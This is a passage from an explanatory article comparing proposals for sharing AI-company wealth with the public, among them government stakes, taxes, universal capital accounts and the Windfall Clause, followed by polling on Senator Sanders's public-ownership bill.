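Trump is also interested in stakes, but as an investor, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). He said in June that pieces of the companies "could be given to the American public". His administration has already made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion, by Schena's count, often in exchange for federal money. It took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special powers over the company's decisions, according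 to PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom*. Income from these stakes goes to the government with no set purpose, so a worker who lost her job to AI would have no claim on it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers taxes. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give individuals their own investments. Taxes give the government money without giving it votes in the companies, and they are much easier to adjust than ownership. But a tax on profits raises little while companies make losses, and their owners can keep lobbying to lower it.

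An older plan, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits for the benefit of people everywhere. In its illustrative scale, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

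World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the first $120 billion of yearly profit would be exempt. A company that made $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion:

$$0.01 \times 1{,}080 + 0.20 \times 1{,}800 \approx 371 \text{ (billions of dollars)}$$

That is slightly more than Sanders's fund is supposed to pay, but no company is anywhere near such profits. Making the promise today therefore costs a company little, which was part of the plan's appeal. The difficulty would come later, because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

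| Plan | Who pays | Who receives | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Existing shareholders | Americans, as Congress decides | A federal commission |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Every American citizen | Undecided |
| 5% of OpenAI | OpenAI's other shareholders | The US government | Undecided |
| Trump's stakes | Companies, often in return for federal money | The US government | Depends on the deal |
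| Amodei's taxes | AI companies or investors | People who need income support | No shares change hands |
| Universal capital accounts | Undecided | Individuals | Depends on the design |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that promised and then grew very rich | People worldwide | Existing shareholders |

The Trump administration already holds stakes in companies such as Intel, but none of the other plans appears to have taken effect by December 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported in late August that, as of July, the White House had published no details of its ideas for stakes in private AI companies. No major AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. He can reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, but many Democrats would probably oppose it, and Trump could veto it.

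### How many Americans support it

The polling looks much better for Sanders. The research company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about AI on 18 and 19 June, just as he published the bill (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Half of them read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% of this group supported the idea. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favour. Chance alone could produce a five-point gap between groups this small. Verasight names no outside sponsor, so it presumably paid for the survey itself.

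Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when it was presented without Sanders's name.

Much of the support is weak, however. Among people who read the version without his name, 21% supported the idea strongly and 48% "somewhat". The results list no option for people who weren't sure. When the same survey offered that option on other AI questions, between a third and just over half of people chose it. The question also left out the government's votes on company boards and the cost to people who already own shares.

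Support for public ownership depends heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2025, only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). In another poll that month, 62% favoured government stakes in companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayers' money, The Washington Times (2025) reported. People seem to like public ownership more when it is described as a fund that belongs to them, or as a return on their taxes, than when it is described as the government owning companies.

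AI companies would have plenty of money to remind voters which of these they were getting. Campaign spending seems to work better on ballot measures than in general elections, and opinion on an unfamiliar question like this one would probably be even easier to influence. The 69% figure is therefore best read as the support Sanders had before anyone had spent money arguing against him.
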